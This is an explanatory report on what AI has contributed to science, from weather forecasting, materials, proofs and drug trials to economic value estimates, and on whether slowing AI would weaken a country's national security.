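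Wessel and colleagues therefore compared whole sets of forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based set, compared with 9 to 21% for two AI models from Google DeepMind. Weather services usually correct the physics forecasts statistically before issuing them, and a standard correction reduced the physics set's share to between 9 and 16%. But the corrected forecasts predicted records too often, and the AI models were still more accurate overall. The study covers only heat in one year, so physics models may still be better for extreme wind or cold.

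Researchers are also extending AI models to harder forecasts. Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental ECMWF model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the physics-based system from the second week on. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes another that forecasts directly from observations, without a physics-based estimate of the starting state.

Weather forecasting is the closest parallel to AlphaFold, but its accuracy has improved less. Winning scores at CASP more than doubled between 2016 and 2020. Weather services already had good forecasts, and they have used AI mainly to make them cheaper and somewhat better.

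### New materials

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. A crystal is stable here if no combination of other known compounds of the same elements has a lower energy, so it does not tend to break down into them. The system generated candidates, estimated their energies with a neural network, checked the promising ones with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, and added the results to its training data. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind places GNoME alongside AlphaFold and describes it as "charting new universes of stable materials".

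The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds were close variants of known crystals, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

GNoME had plenty of data and a precise goal, but that goal was to predict a crystal's calculated energy. Chemists can't tell from a low energy how to make the crystal or whether it would work well in a battery. GNoME was also not tested in a contest like CASP.

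Google DeepMind pointed out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted. This is some evidence that the predictions are accurate, but not that GNoME sped up research, because those laboratories had not used it.

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley Lab, provided a more direct test. It chose its targets with the help of computed data, including Google DeepMind's, and in 2023 its team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the products was new. The predictions had assumed each element occupied its own fixed sites in the crystal. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, different elements had probably mixed randomly across the same sites, so the product was a known substance.

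GNoME's list of 380,000 candidates may still help chemists decide what to try. But the candidates are predictions, and GNoME's scientific value depends on how many of them lead to useful materials.

### The study that MIT disowned

For about six months, the best evidence that AI speeds up materials research seemed to be *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described a large US company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation.

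Research on AlphaFold lacks this kind of evidence. Random assignment would have dealt with the problem that productive scientists may be the first to adopt new tools, and the study claimed to follow discoveries through to products. The study spread quickly. Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to it, and Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) referred to it, though the magazine later had to add a warning.

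In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn but said that privacy law and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its internal review. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists named in the paper's acknowledgments, said that they had taken their concerns to the university and that nobody should rely on the findings.

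The figures are now no evidence either way, so we know no more than before about whether AI helps materials laboratories. The paper's rapid success is a reason for caution about other striking numbers in this field, because it had not been peer reviewed and outsiders could not easily check data from an unnamed company. It probably became so prominent because hardly anyone else had measured what AI does inside an industrial laboratory. Later claims that rest on the 44% figure should be discarded too.

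### Proofs and calculations

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and it has an even better test than CASP, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In 2026, AI agents (language models that can use tools such as web search and programming) solved several famous open problems.

The Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that it can, and also released a formal proof. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists this result along with the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns an infinite grid whose links are each open with the same probability. An infinite connected network appears above some critical probability, and the conjecture is that there is none at exactly that probability. AI also disproved a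 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

Chandra and colleagues note that agents have not yet made a comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics, but found that the best ones are extremely good at calculation. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. One problem was to adapt a published calculation about a type of black hole from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions, which had taken an author of the original paper about a day.

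OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the better of two open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, got 27. The graders had at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but those answers turned out to be right after the experts found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. They had asked contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them. Some contributors had used AI to help with their solutions, so those solutions may have leaked. Only the final answer was graded.

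Other tests give lower scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, also graded intermediate steps, and the five models they tested fully solved 49 to 68% of the problems that asked for a derivation of a published result. When the problems changed the theoretical assumptions and the models had no tools, they solved 19 to 74%. Some low scores on other tests may be due to grading errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded answers found broken evaluations, and that leading models scored close to the maximum on the main tests.

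Choosing a worthwhile problem seems to be harder for the models than solving one. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience and not measurement, that agents asked for new problems tend to dwell on details a physicist would find uninteresting. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist, describes something similar in *Claude-shaped science* (2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website. He used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

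### More ideas than laboratories can test

Most scientists have no equivalent of a proof checker and have to test their ideas with experiments. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

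Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Scientific American) that about 44% of respondents in the same survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with just over five.

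Speeding up desk work may do little for the pace of discovery when most of the work happens in the laboratory. In a hypothetical project with three months of desk work (reading, analysis and writing) and nine months of laboratory work, AI that halved the desk work would shorten the project from twelve months to ten and a half, or by about 12%. In mathematics, where almost all the work is desk work, the same tool could nearly halve the total.

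The survey has weaknesses. The scientists estimated their own savings and came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, ran the study with the research group MIT FutureTech. But these biases would probably make AI look more useful, so they do not easily explain why so many respondents reported growing backlogs.

Automation could eventually relieve the laboratory bottleneck. James Zou, who works on AI for biomedicine at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

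### From specialised tools to general-purpose models

Most scientists don't need to predict protein structures. Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research, and few people raise their hands. According to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, 80 to 90% say yes when Xu asks whether they would like a junior PhD student instead. General-purpose AI models are closer to the student because they can help with many kinds of research.

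So far, scientists mostly use these models for routine work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic studied 207,049 research sessions with Claude and found that data analysis was the largest use, at about a third of ordinary sessions and almost half of those with its coding tool. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* adds that the scientists surveyed gave more weight to having ideas and gathering data. Both studies come from companies that sell the models, and they cover different products and users, which may be why their findings about the main use differ.

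AI models are starting to do more of the research itself. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman discusses two systems that appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses and proposes experiments. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, found a possible treatment for the dry form of macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In a few hours, each system did reading and analysis that might take a research team weeks or months. But a candidate treatment still needs years of trials, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for governments and funders.

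General-purpose models have not made specialised tools obsolete. Codreanu and colleagues catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models and found that scientists use them about as much as they use coding assistants. Scientists mostly use language models for code, analysis and writing, and specialised models to make predictions and generate data. Zou has also combined the two in systems where language models direct research and use tools such as AlphaFold to predict structures.

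Specialised models still produce the best weather forecasts and the best predictions for unfamiliar proteins, but the most important new results of 2026 were mathematical proofs from general-purpose models. AlphaFold is a specialised model, so its record is weak evidence of what a country would gain from general-purpose ones. The proofs are better evidence, but mathematics does not need the laboratory work that slows most other sciences.

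## What have the gains been worth in money?

The quickest way to estimate AlphaFold's value in money is to multiply the number of structures in its database by the cost of determining one experimentally. The database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and Hill and Stein put the cost of an experimental structure at around $100,000. The total is about $20 trillion, or about a sixth of annual world output.

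The sum is not a valid estimate because hardly anyone would have bought these structures at that price. Laboratories deposited about 8,600 structures a year between 2017 and early 2024, according to Hill and Stein. At $100,000 each, those cost less than $1 billion a year. At that pace, laboratories would have needed more than 23,000 years to cover 200 million proteins, most of which come from organisms that few people study.

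Something is worth no more to a buyer than what the buyer would give up to get it. A laboratory might pay $100,000 for the structure of the protein it works on, $2,000 each for ten related structures, and $1 each for a thousand others that might be useful. A free database of all 1,011 structures would then be worth $121,000 to that laboratory. Valuing every structure at $100,000 would overstate this as $101 million.

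The $20 trillion did not show up as a saving either. Laboratories deposited experimental structures at about the same rate after 2021 as before, so they probably spent about as much on them, unless each structure became much cheaper to produce.

AlphaFold could also be worth more than laboratories used to spend on finding protein structures. A biologist who would never have spent $100,000 on a structure may get a good idea from a free one, as Andrea Pauli's team did with its zebrafish proteins. That gain doesn't appear in any budget, so economists have to estimate it in other ways.

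### Pricing a free database

Frontier Economics' *Open data* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to value these gains in money. EMBL-EBI, which runs about 30 public collections of biological data, including the AlphaFold Database, commissioned the study. Frontier surveyed more than 2,500 users and scaled their answers up to the estimated 520,000 people who use the collections directly each year. The results therefore cover all of EMBL-EBI's data, not just AlphaFold.

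One method is to ask people what they would pay for access. The average answer was £3,352 a year, which comes to £1.7 billion for all users, or 16 times what the collections cost to run. Of those who explained their answer, 38% based it on what they or their institution could afford, which suggests that the data are worth more to them than they said. Another 17% guessed or had no clear reason. People may also overstate what they would pay when they know they won't be charged.

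A second method values the time that users save. They reported saving an average of 11 hours a week, worth £11.8 billion a year in total, or about £22,700 per user. That is nearly seven times what users said they would pay. Tight budgets explain some of the gap, but the 11-hour figure is also doubtful. The average user spends 31 hours a week on research and has to imagine doing that work without data that may have been available for their whole career. When asked how they had reached their figure, 27% of those who replied said they couldn't estimate it or rejected the question, and 11% said they had guessed. Frontier Economics found that dropping these answers made no material difference, but that doesn't rule out overestimates by the remaining users.

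The consultants also valued the time people spend using the data, reasoning that they would do something else if it weren't worth the time. This gave £5.8 billion, down from £6.7 billion in 2021. The measure is awkward because a website that gets people to their answer sooner makes the data look less valuable.

The last estimate, £6.3 billion a year, is for the returns to society from the research that the data make possible. The consultants added the value of the time saved to the value of the time users spent with the data on research that would otherwise have been impossible, then multiplied the total by 40%, an average rate of return on research spending. Dividing £6.3 billion by 40% gives a total of nearly £16 billion. Three quarters of that is the value of the same 11 hours saved each week, so adding the £6.3 billion to the £11.8 billion would count those hours twice. If users save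 half as much time as they think, the returns fall to just under £4 billion.

EMBL's *Economic impact report examines the value of open biodata infrastructure* puts the largest of these figures, £11.8 billion, at the top of the page. The consultants call their approach conservative, and it is in one respect, because the estimates leave out people who use EMBL-EBI's data only through other databases and tools built on it. More than a third of respondents build such databases and tools.

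AlphaFold's share is guesswork. About 8% of respondents named the AlphaFold Database as the collection they used most, behind UniProt (protein sequences and functions) with 24% and Ensembl (genomes) with 18%. Splitting the value in the same proportions would give the AlphaFold Database about £140 million a year by willingness to pay, or £940 million by time saved. This split is very crude, because people can value a resource without using it most, and it leaves out everyone who runs AlphaFold on their own computers. But even at ten times the higher figure, the total would take well over a thousand years to reach $20 trillion.

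Frontier Economics studied the AlphaFold Database separately, but it examined the database's effect on research, not its monetary value. The consultants compared papers that mention the database with papers that cite only the AlphaFold 2 method. On a scale from 0 (identical topics) to 1 (no overlap), the difference between the two groups was 0.41. For comparison, the difference between papers mentioning the PDB published before 2021 and those published after was 0.33, so the database seems to reach different research from the method alone. Papers that mention the database also covered a wider range of topics, but they did not appear in a wider range of journals.

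The study's second finding is weaker. Excluding Covid-19 research, the number of papers that mention the PDB, the AlphaFold Database or the AlphaFold 2 method rose by 37% after the AlphaFold Database opened, but the number that mention the PDB fell by 1%. Two of the three resources did not exist before 2021, so the count can rise when biologists look up predicted structures for papers they would have written anyway. The consultants conclude that the AlphaFold Database is supporting new research, but acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect.

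### Isomorphic Labs

If AlphaFold turns out to be worth far more than this, it will probably be through medicine, where one successful drug can bring in billions of dollars a year. Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs inside Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021 to design drugs with AI. The company has raised $7.7 billion from investors, with $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) describes the two 2026 rounds as the largest in biotechnology that year.

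Two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led Isomorphic's latest funding round. Alphabet invested again, alongside the UK government's Sovereign AI Fund and two other state-backed funds, MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore. If Isomorphic's drugs succeed, the profits will go to investors in several countries.

Isomorphic Labs' main product so far is a set of models it calls its drug design engine. Unlike AlphaFold 3, the engine estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, which helps chemists decide what to make and test. In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that the engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how small molecules fit proteins.

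No patient had taken one of the company's drugs by the November funding round. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good laboratory and animal results in cancer and immunology, but was still moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". So the $7.7 billion reflects investors' hopes, and from society's point of view it is so far a cost. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites an estimate that developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, and at that price the money Isomorphic has raised would pay for about three drugs.

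AlphaFold-style predictions also have a small market of their own. Boltz, a company that grew out of MIT, gives away open-source models for predicting how biological molecules fit together and sells services built on them. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, reports that Boltz raised $110 million in November and works with six of the world's 20 largest drug companies. Paying customers are better evidence of value than survey answers, though a funding round doesn't show how much they pay.

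### AI drugs in trials

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Several have reached the last stage of testing, and some have failed.

| Drug and developer | Disease | What AI did | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds, alongside physics simulations | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
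| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 began in September 2026 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Two Phase 3 trials, with results due from late 2028 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Identified the candidate | Failed in an early trial |

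Zasocitinib is the closest to the market and has the best results. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. In two large trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. *EADV 2026* (Campbell, 2026) reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu, a rival pill that acts on the same enzyme. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that this was zasocitinib's second win over an approved drug.

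pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) cites analysts who think zasocitinib could eventually sell $5 billion a year, if regulators also approve it for other diseases. Such forecasts often miss. Bristol Myers Squibb had high hopes for Sotyktu too when it launched the drug in 2022, but sales in 2025 were only $291 million.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to zasocitinib's success. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, which introduces an interview with Takeda's head of the programme, attributes the drug's close fit to an AI-driven design. But Peter Tummino, research chief at Nimbus, which discovered the drug, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. AlphaFold deserves little credit, because Nimbus had the compound before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021.

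Rentosertib has a stronger claim to the label, since AI produced both the molecule and the idea of targeting a protein called TNIK. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. That is promising, but the groups were small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that gets worse over years. The new trial will follow about 320 people in China for a year, and its main results are due in October 2029.

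Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have done better than traditional ones in Phase 1 trials, but the advantage may not last into later phases. An advantage in Phase 1 alone would be worth fairly little. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, and about 70% of all drugs pass. Only about 33% of those pass Phase 2, which tests whether the drug seems to work, and 25 to 30% of the rest pass Phase 3. Of 100 drugs that enter trials, about six get through all three phases. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 90% and changed nothing else, about eight would. Most drugs fail later, often because they don't work well enough in patients, and a molecule that fits its target better won't help if the target was badly chosen. Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research towards newly predicted proteins, which fits with this.

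### AI companies buy biotech firms

In 2026 the makers of general-purpose models entered the business, and Dogum lists three purchases. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio in April, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, and later disclosed that it had also bought Mithril Medicine. OpenAI announced in October that it was acquiring Orchestra Bio, on undisclosed terms.

Mithril is the most unusual of the three because it had one full-time employee. 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes how Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories, track contracts and data, and plan experiments. Tranbarger was developing antibodies for two rare muscle diseases. One antibody went from an idea to a first test in mice in under 18 months. Four of eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with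 one in the highest-dose group.

These are small numbers, and mice often respond to drugs that later fail in people. Human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*. The size of the staff is the more interesting result for now, because a company that needs one employee can afford to work on diseases with few patients. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Anthropic intends to concentrate on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. If that works, sales would understate the drugs' value, since a cure for a rare disease may be worth a great deal to the few people who have it but bring in little money.

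Anthropic has also released figures from its partners. 龙 relays that Enveda, a drug company, used Claude to check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude found all 11 problems human reviewers had found and seven they had missed, and cut the reviewers' time from more than 25 hours to under three. It also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, a task that usually takes people about three months.

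### Why a tenfold gain can shrink to almost nothing

Drug development takes about twelve years, so finishing that one document in four hours instead of three months would shorten the whole project by only about 2%, even if everyone at Enveda had been waiting for it.

Computer engineers use a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole then becomes

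1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. The part under the line is the new total time as a fraction of the old. If AI makes one third of the work ten times faster, the other two thirds still take 0.667 of the old total, and the accelerated third takes 0.033. Together that is 0.70, and 1 divided by 0.70 is 1.43. A tenfold gain on a third of the work makes the whole only 1.43 times faster. If AI did that third instantly, the whole would still be only 1.5 times faster, because the remaining two thirds are the bottleneck.

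Vas Narasimhan, the head of the Swiss drug company Novartis, expects more than this. According to The Decoder, he thinks new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 times. His estimate can be checked against the FDA's typical trial durations. Phase 1 takes several months, Phase 2 up to two years and Phase 3 up to four, so a slow set of trials takes about six and a half years. Everything else takes the remaining five and a half years, or 46% of the total. If AI made all of that ten times faster, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.7, which would cut the twelve years to about seven.

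Narasimhan's forecast is possible if nearly everything outside the trials speeds up enormously, including animal studies and the FDA's review. If AI made only two years of reading, design and paperwork ten times faster, the project would still take more than ten years. The other way to reach seven or eight years is to shorten the trials. AI may help companies plan them and recruit patients sooner, but a trial that has to follow patients for a year will take at least a year. Anthropic would benefit from promising more, but Dataconomy reports that the company's Kauderer-Abrams said AI could not shorten clinical trials.

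Narasimhan also thinks better predictions of safety could double the share of drugs that succeed, from 8% to 16%. This may matter more than the time saved. At 8%, a company has to try about 12 drugs for each one it gets approved, and at 16%, about six. If each attempt costs the same, the cost of an approved drug would fall by half. Amdahl's law doesn't capture this saving because it covers only how long the work takes.

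The formula also treats *s* as fixed, while AI is taking on more kinds of work. If AI could make 90% of a project ten times faster, the whole project would run more than five times faster. Most of the improvement comes when the last slow steps disappear. If robots soon run most experiments, the gains should be much larger than the present record suggests.

### From one industry to national growth

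The same formula helps explain why economists disagree so widely about what AI will do for a whole economy. Here *s* is the share of all work that AI speeds up, and the result is a rise in output per worker. If AI made a third of an economy's work ten times faster, and people still wanted the same mix of goods and services, output would rise by 43%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 3.6 percentage points to growth each year. Growth would then drop back unless AI sped up other work.

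Daron Acemoglu, one of the MIT economists who disowned the materials study, made one of the lowest estimates. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that about a fifth of the work in the US economy was exposed to AI, but that companies would find it profitable to automate less than a quarter of that within ten years. This makes *s* about 4.6%. AI would cut the total costs of those tasks by about 14%, which is the same as making them 1.17 times faster. The formula then gives a gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade.

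Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the bank Goldman Sachs came to a much higher figure in 2023. They estimated that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years once most companies had adopted it. That would leave productivity about 16% higher than otherwise, as if AI had made 15% of all work ten times faster. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, the low estimate is worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade and the high one nearly $5 trillion. (The two measure productivity slightly differently, but this is a small part of the gap.)

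Both estimates predate the models of 2026, which can do far more than the economists had in mind. Acemoglu's 4.6% therefore looks too low for what AI could do, though companies may be slow to use it. Both estimates also mainly cover savings from doing existing work more cheaply. Acemoglu chose to leave out new scientific discoveries because he expected little from them within ten years. If AI does speed up science overall, the effect could be larger and last longer, because each discovery makes later ones easier and the growth rate could rise.

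AlphaFold-style tools account for very little of either estimate. Users worldwide say that all of EMBL-EBI's data together saves them £11.8 billion a year, and even that is less than 0.02% of world output. A successful drug or two would add several billion dollars a year. The trillions in the higher estimate depend on general-purpose models doing ordinary work in every industry.

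## Why would slowing AI weaken a country?

AlphaFold-style tools have earned little money so far, but politicians treat AI for science as a source of national power. Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI, in *Executive Order 14363* (2025). He compared it to the Manhattan Project and promised faster discovery, more productive workers, stronger national security and "global strategic leadership". If AI delivers all of these benefits, a rule that slows it will deprive the country of some of them.

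### The argument in six steps

People who make this argument rarely spell it out in full. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. AI speeds up science. It predicts protein structures in minutes, and it now proves theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.
2. Faster science makes a country richer, through new drugs, materials and industries.
3. Wealth and science become military and diplomatic strength. A rich country can afford a bigger army, its laboratories improve its weapons, and other countries make concessions to get its technology.
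4. The proposed restriction would slow the AI that produces these gains.
5. Rivals would not slow down as much.
6. The strength lost would outweigh any security gained, for example from fewer accidents or less misuse.

If all six steps hold, the restriction leaves the country less secure than it would otherwise have been.

The Trump administration has endorsed most of these steps in writing. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) calls the economy "the necessary foundation of our military" and credits the technology sector with giving American forces a "qualitative edge" and the country more influence abroad. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing" AI. Trump told CBS in November 2026 that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want rules that put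 the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He said China has no such restrictions.

The argument fails if any one of its steps fails. If AI doesn't speed up science, slowing it won't reduce discoveries. If faster science doesn't make the country richer, it can add strength only through direct use in weapons, and most research is never used that way. Wealth doesn't automatically become military power either. Postwar Japan built the world's second-largest economy but chose to keep its armed forces small. A restriction on chatbots for children wouldn't affect protein prediction, and a restriction that rivals matched wouldn't reduce the country's lead.

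Even a real loss of strength can be worth accepting. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) says that mutual restraint can sometimes deny rivals an advantage and save money for higher priorities. Its examples are the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in outer space.

If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 26% chance. The steps probably aren't independent, since AI powerful enough to transform science would probably transform armies too, so the right figure is likely higher. Each step is also a matter of degree. If a rule slowed AI by a fifth, and AI accounted for a fifth of a country's scientific progress, the country would lose about 4% of that progress, before any of it had turned into money or weapons.

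### Weaker than before, or weaker than the rival?

A country suffers an absolute loss if a restriction leaves it weaker than it would have been, and a relative loss if it ends up weaker compared with its rival. Some invented scores for national strength after ten years show the difference:

| Invented example | Home country | Rival | Home country's strength relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody restricts AI | 150 | 120 | 1.25 |
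| Only the home country does | 130 | 120 | 1.08 |
| Both do | 130 | 104 | 1.25 |

The home country loses 20 points whether or not its rival joins in, but its lead shrinks only when it acts alone.

Security against a rival depends mainly on the relative loss, because an army has to deter or defeat a particular opponent. Making submarines 10% harder to hear helps little if the other side's sonar improves by as much. Relative strength doesn't fully determine security, though, since a country whose nuclear missiles would survive a first strike can deter a much stronger one. The absolute loss matters for most other things people want from science, such as cures and higher wages, and for non-military dangers such as epidemics.

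American strategy is mostly about relative strength. The 2025 security strategy commits the United States to preventing any other nation from becoming dominant enough to threaten American interests. It rejects global domination for the United States itself, although the AI Action Plan had announced a race for "global dominance" in AI four months earlier. By that logic, a restriction would weaken the United States least, relative to China, if both countries accepted it, but neither leader seems to want that. Before Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

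### A gradual loss or a decisive one

In the modest version of the argument, a country that slows AI development gradually loses its advantage. Its rival's drones, chips and medicines improve a little faster than its own, and it has time to notice and change course.

In the strong version of the argument, a country that falls behind may never catch up. The first country to build very powerful AI would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), a lead in technology and other resources large enough "to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

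The usual explanation is that AI will take over AI research and each generation of models will build a better one, so a short lead in time will become a huge lead in capability. A six-month lead would give a country about 1.4 times its rival's capability if capability doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. This assumes that the doubling continues and that the rival can't steal or copy the leader's models. Having 64 times the AI capability also would not necessarily give a country 64 times the military power.

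Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the strong version contains four separate claims, and that advocates usually argue only for the last:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have it.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the effort.
- Trying to get it is the best policy even after rivals react.

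Mateusz doubts that a country could achieve such an advantage in practice. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still didn't get the governments it wanted. These cases are imperfect comparisons, because a country might disarm a rival without trying to govern it. But China is much stronger than any of those opponents, and it has nuclear weapons. Mateusz argues that if the race gave both sides more dangerous weapons but neither a decisive advantage, both could end up worse off, in a standoff like the Cold War. A country that expected to lose the race might also attack before its rival won.

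Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, draws the opposite lesson from the nuclear age. He argues that restricting AI in America simply gives the Chinese Communist Party an advantage, and that well-meaning opponents of nuclear weapons supported policies that weakened America and "doomed millions trapped behind the Iron Curtain". The history is awkward for him. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and those were the years in which the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe. A monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever built did not let Washington dictate terms to Moscow. (America had few bombs at first, though, and very powerful AI might have many more uses than a bomb.)

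The strong version also makes the last of the six steps harder to defend. If AI could give one country control of the world, losing control of that AI would be a catastrophe for everyone, so a restriction that reduced that danger would be worth more. *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that Mateusz cites, similarly argues that the assumptions that make racing attractive also imply a high risk of war, loss of control and concentrated power.

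### Who believes which version?

Official American strategy mostly contains the modest version. The August 2026 science strategy says that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats", but it does not predict that whoever builds it first will rule the world. Politicians' unscripted remarks vary more. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's worry that America might "lose our edge", which is the modest version, and Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which sounds more like the strong one.

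Two essays from 2024 did the most to spread the strong version of this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would also restrict its rivals' access to chips and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it.

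On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed within hours. They can support this and still worry about China, because Amodei asked for a global slowdown with international rules, and a country can hold back without losing its lead if its rivals slow down too.

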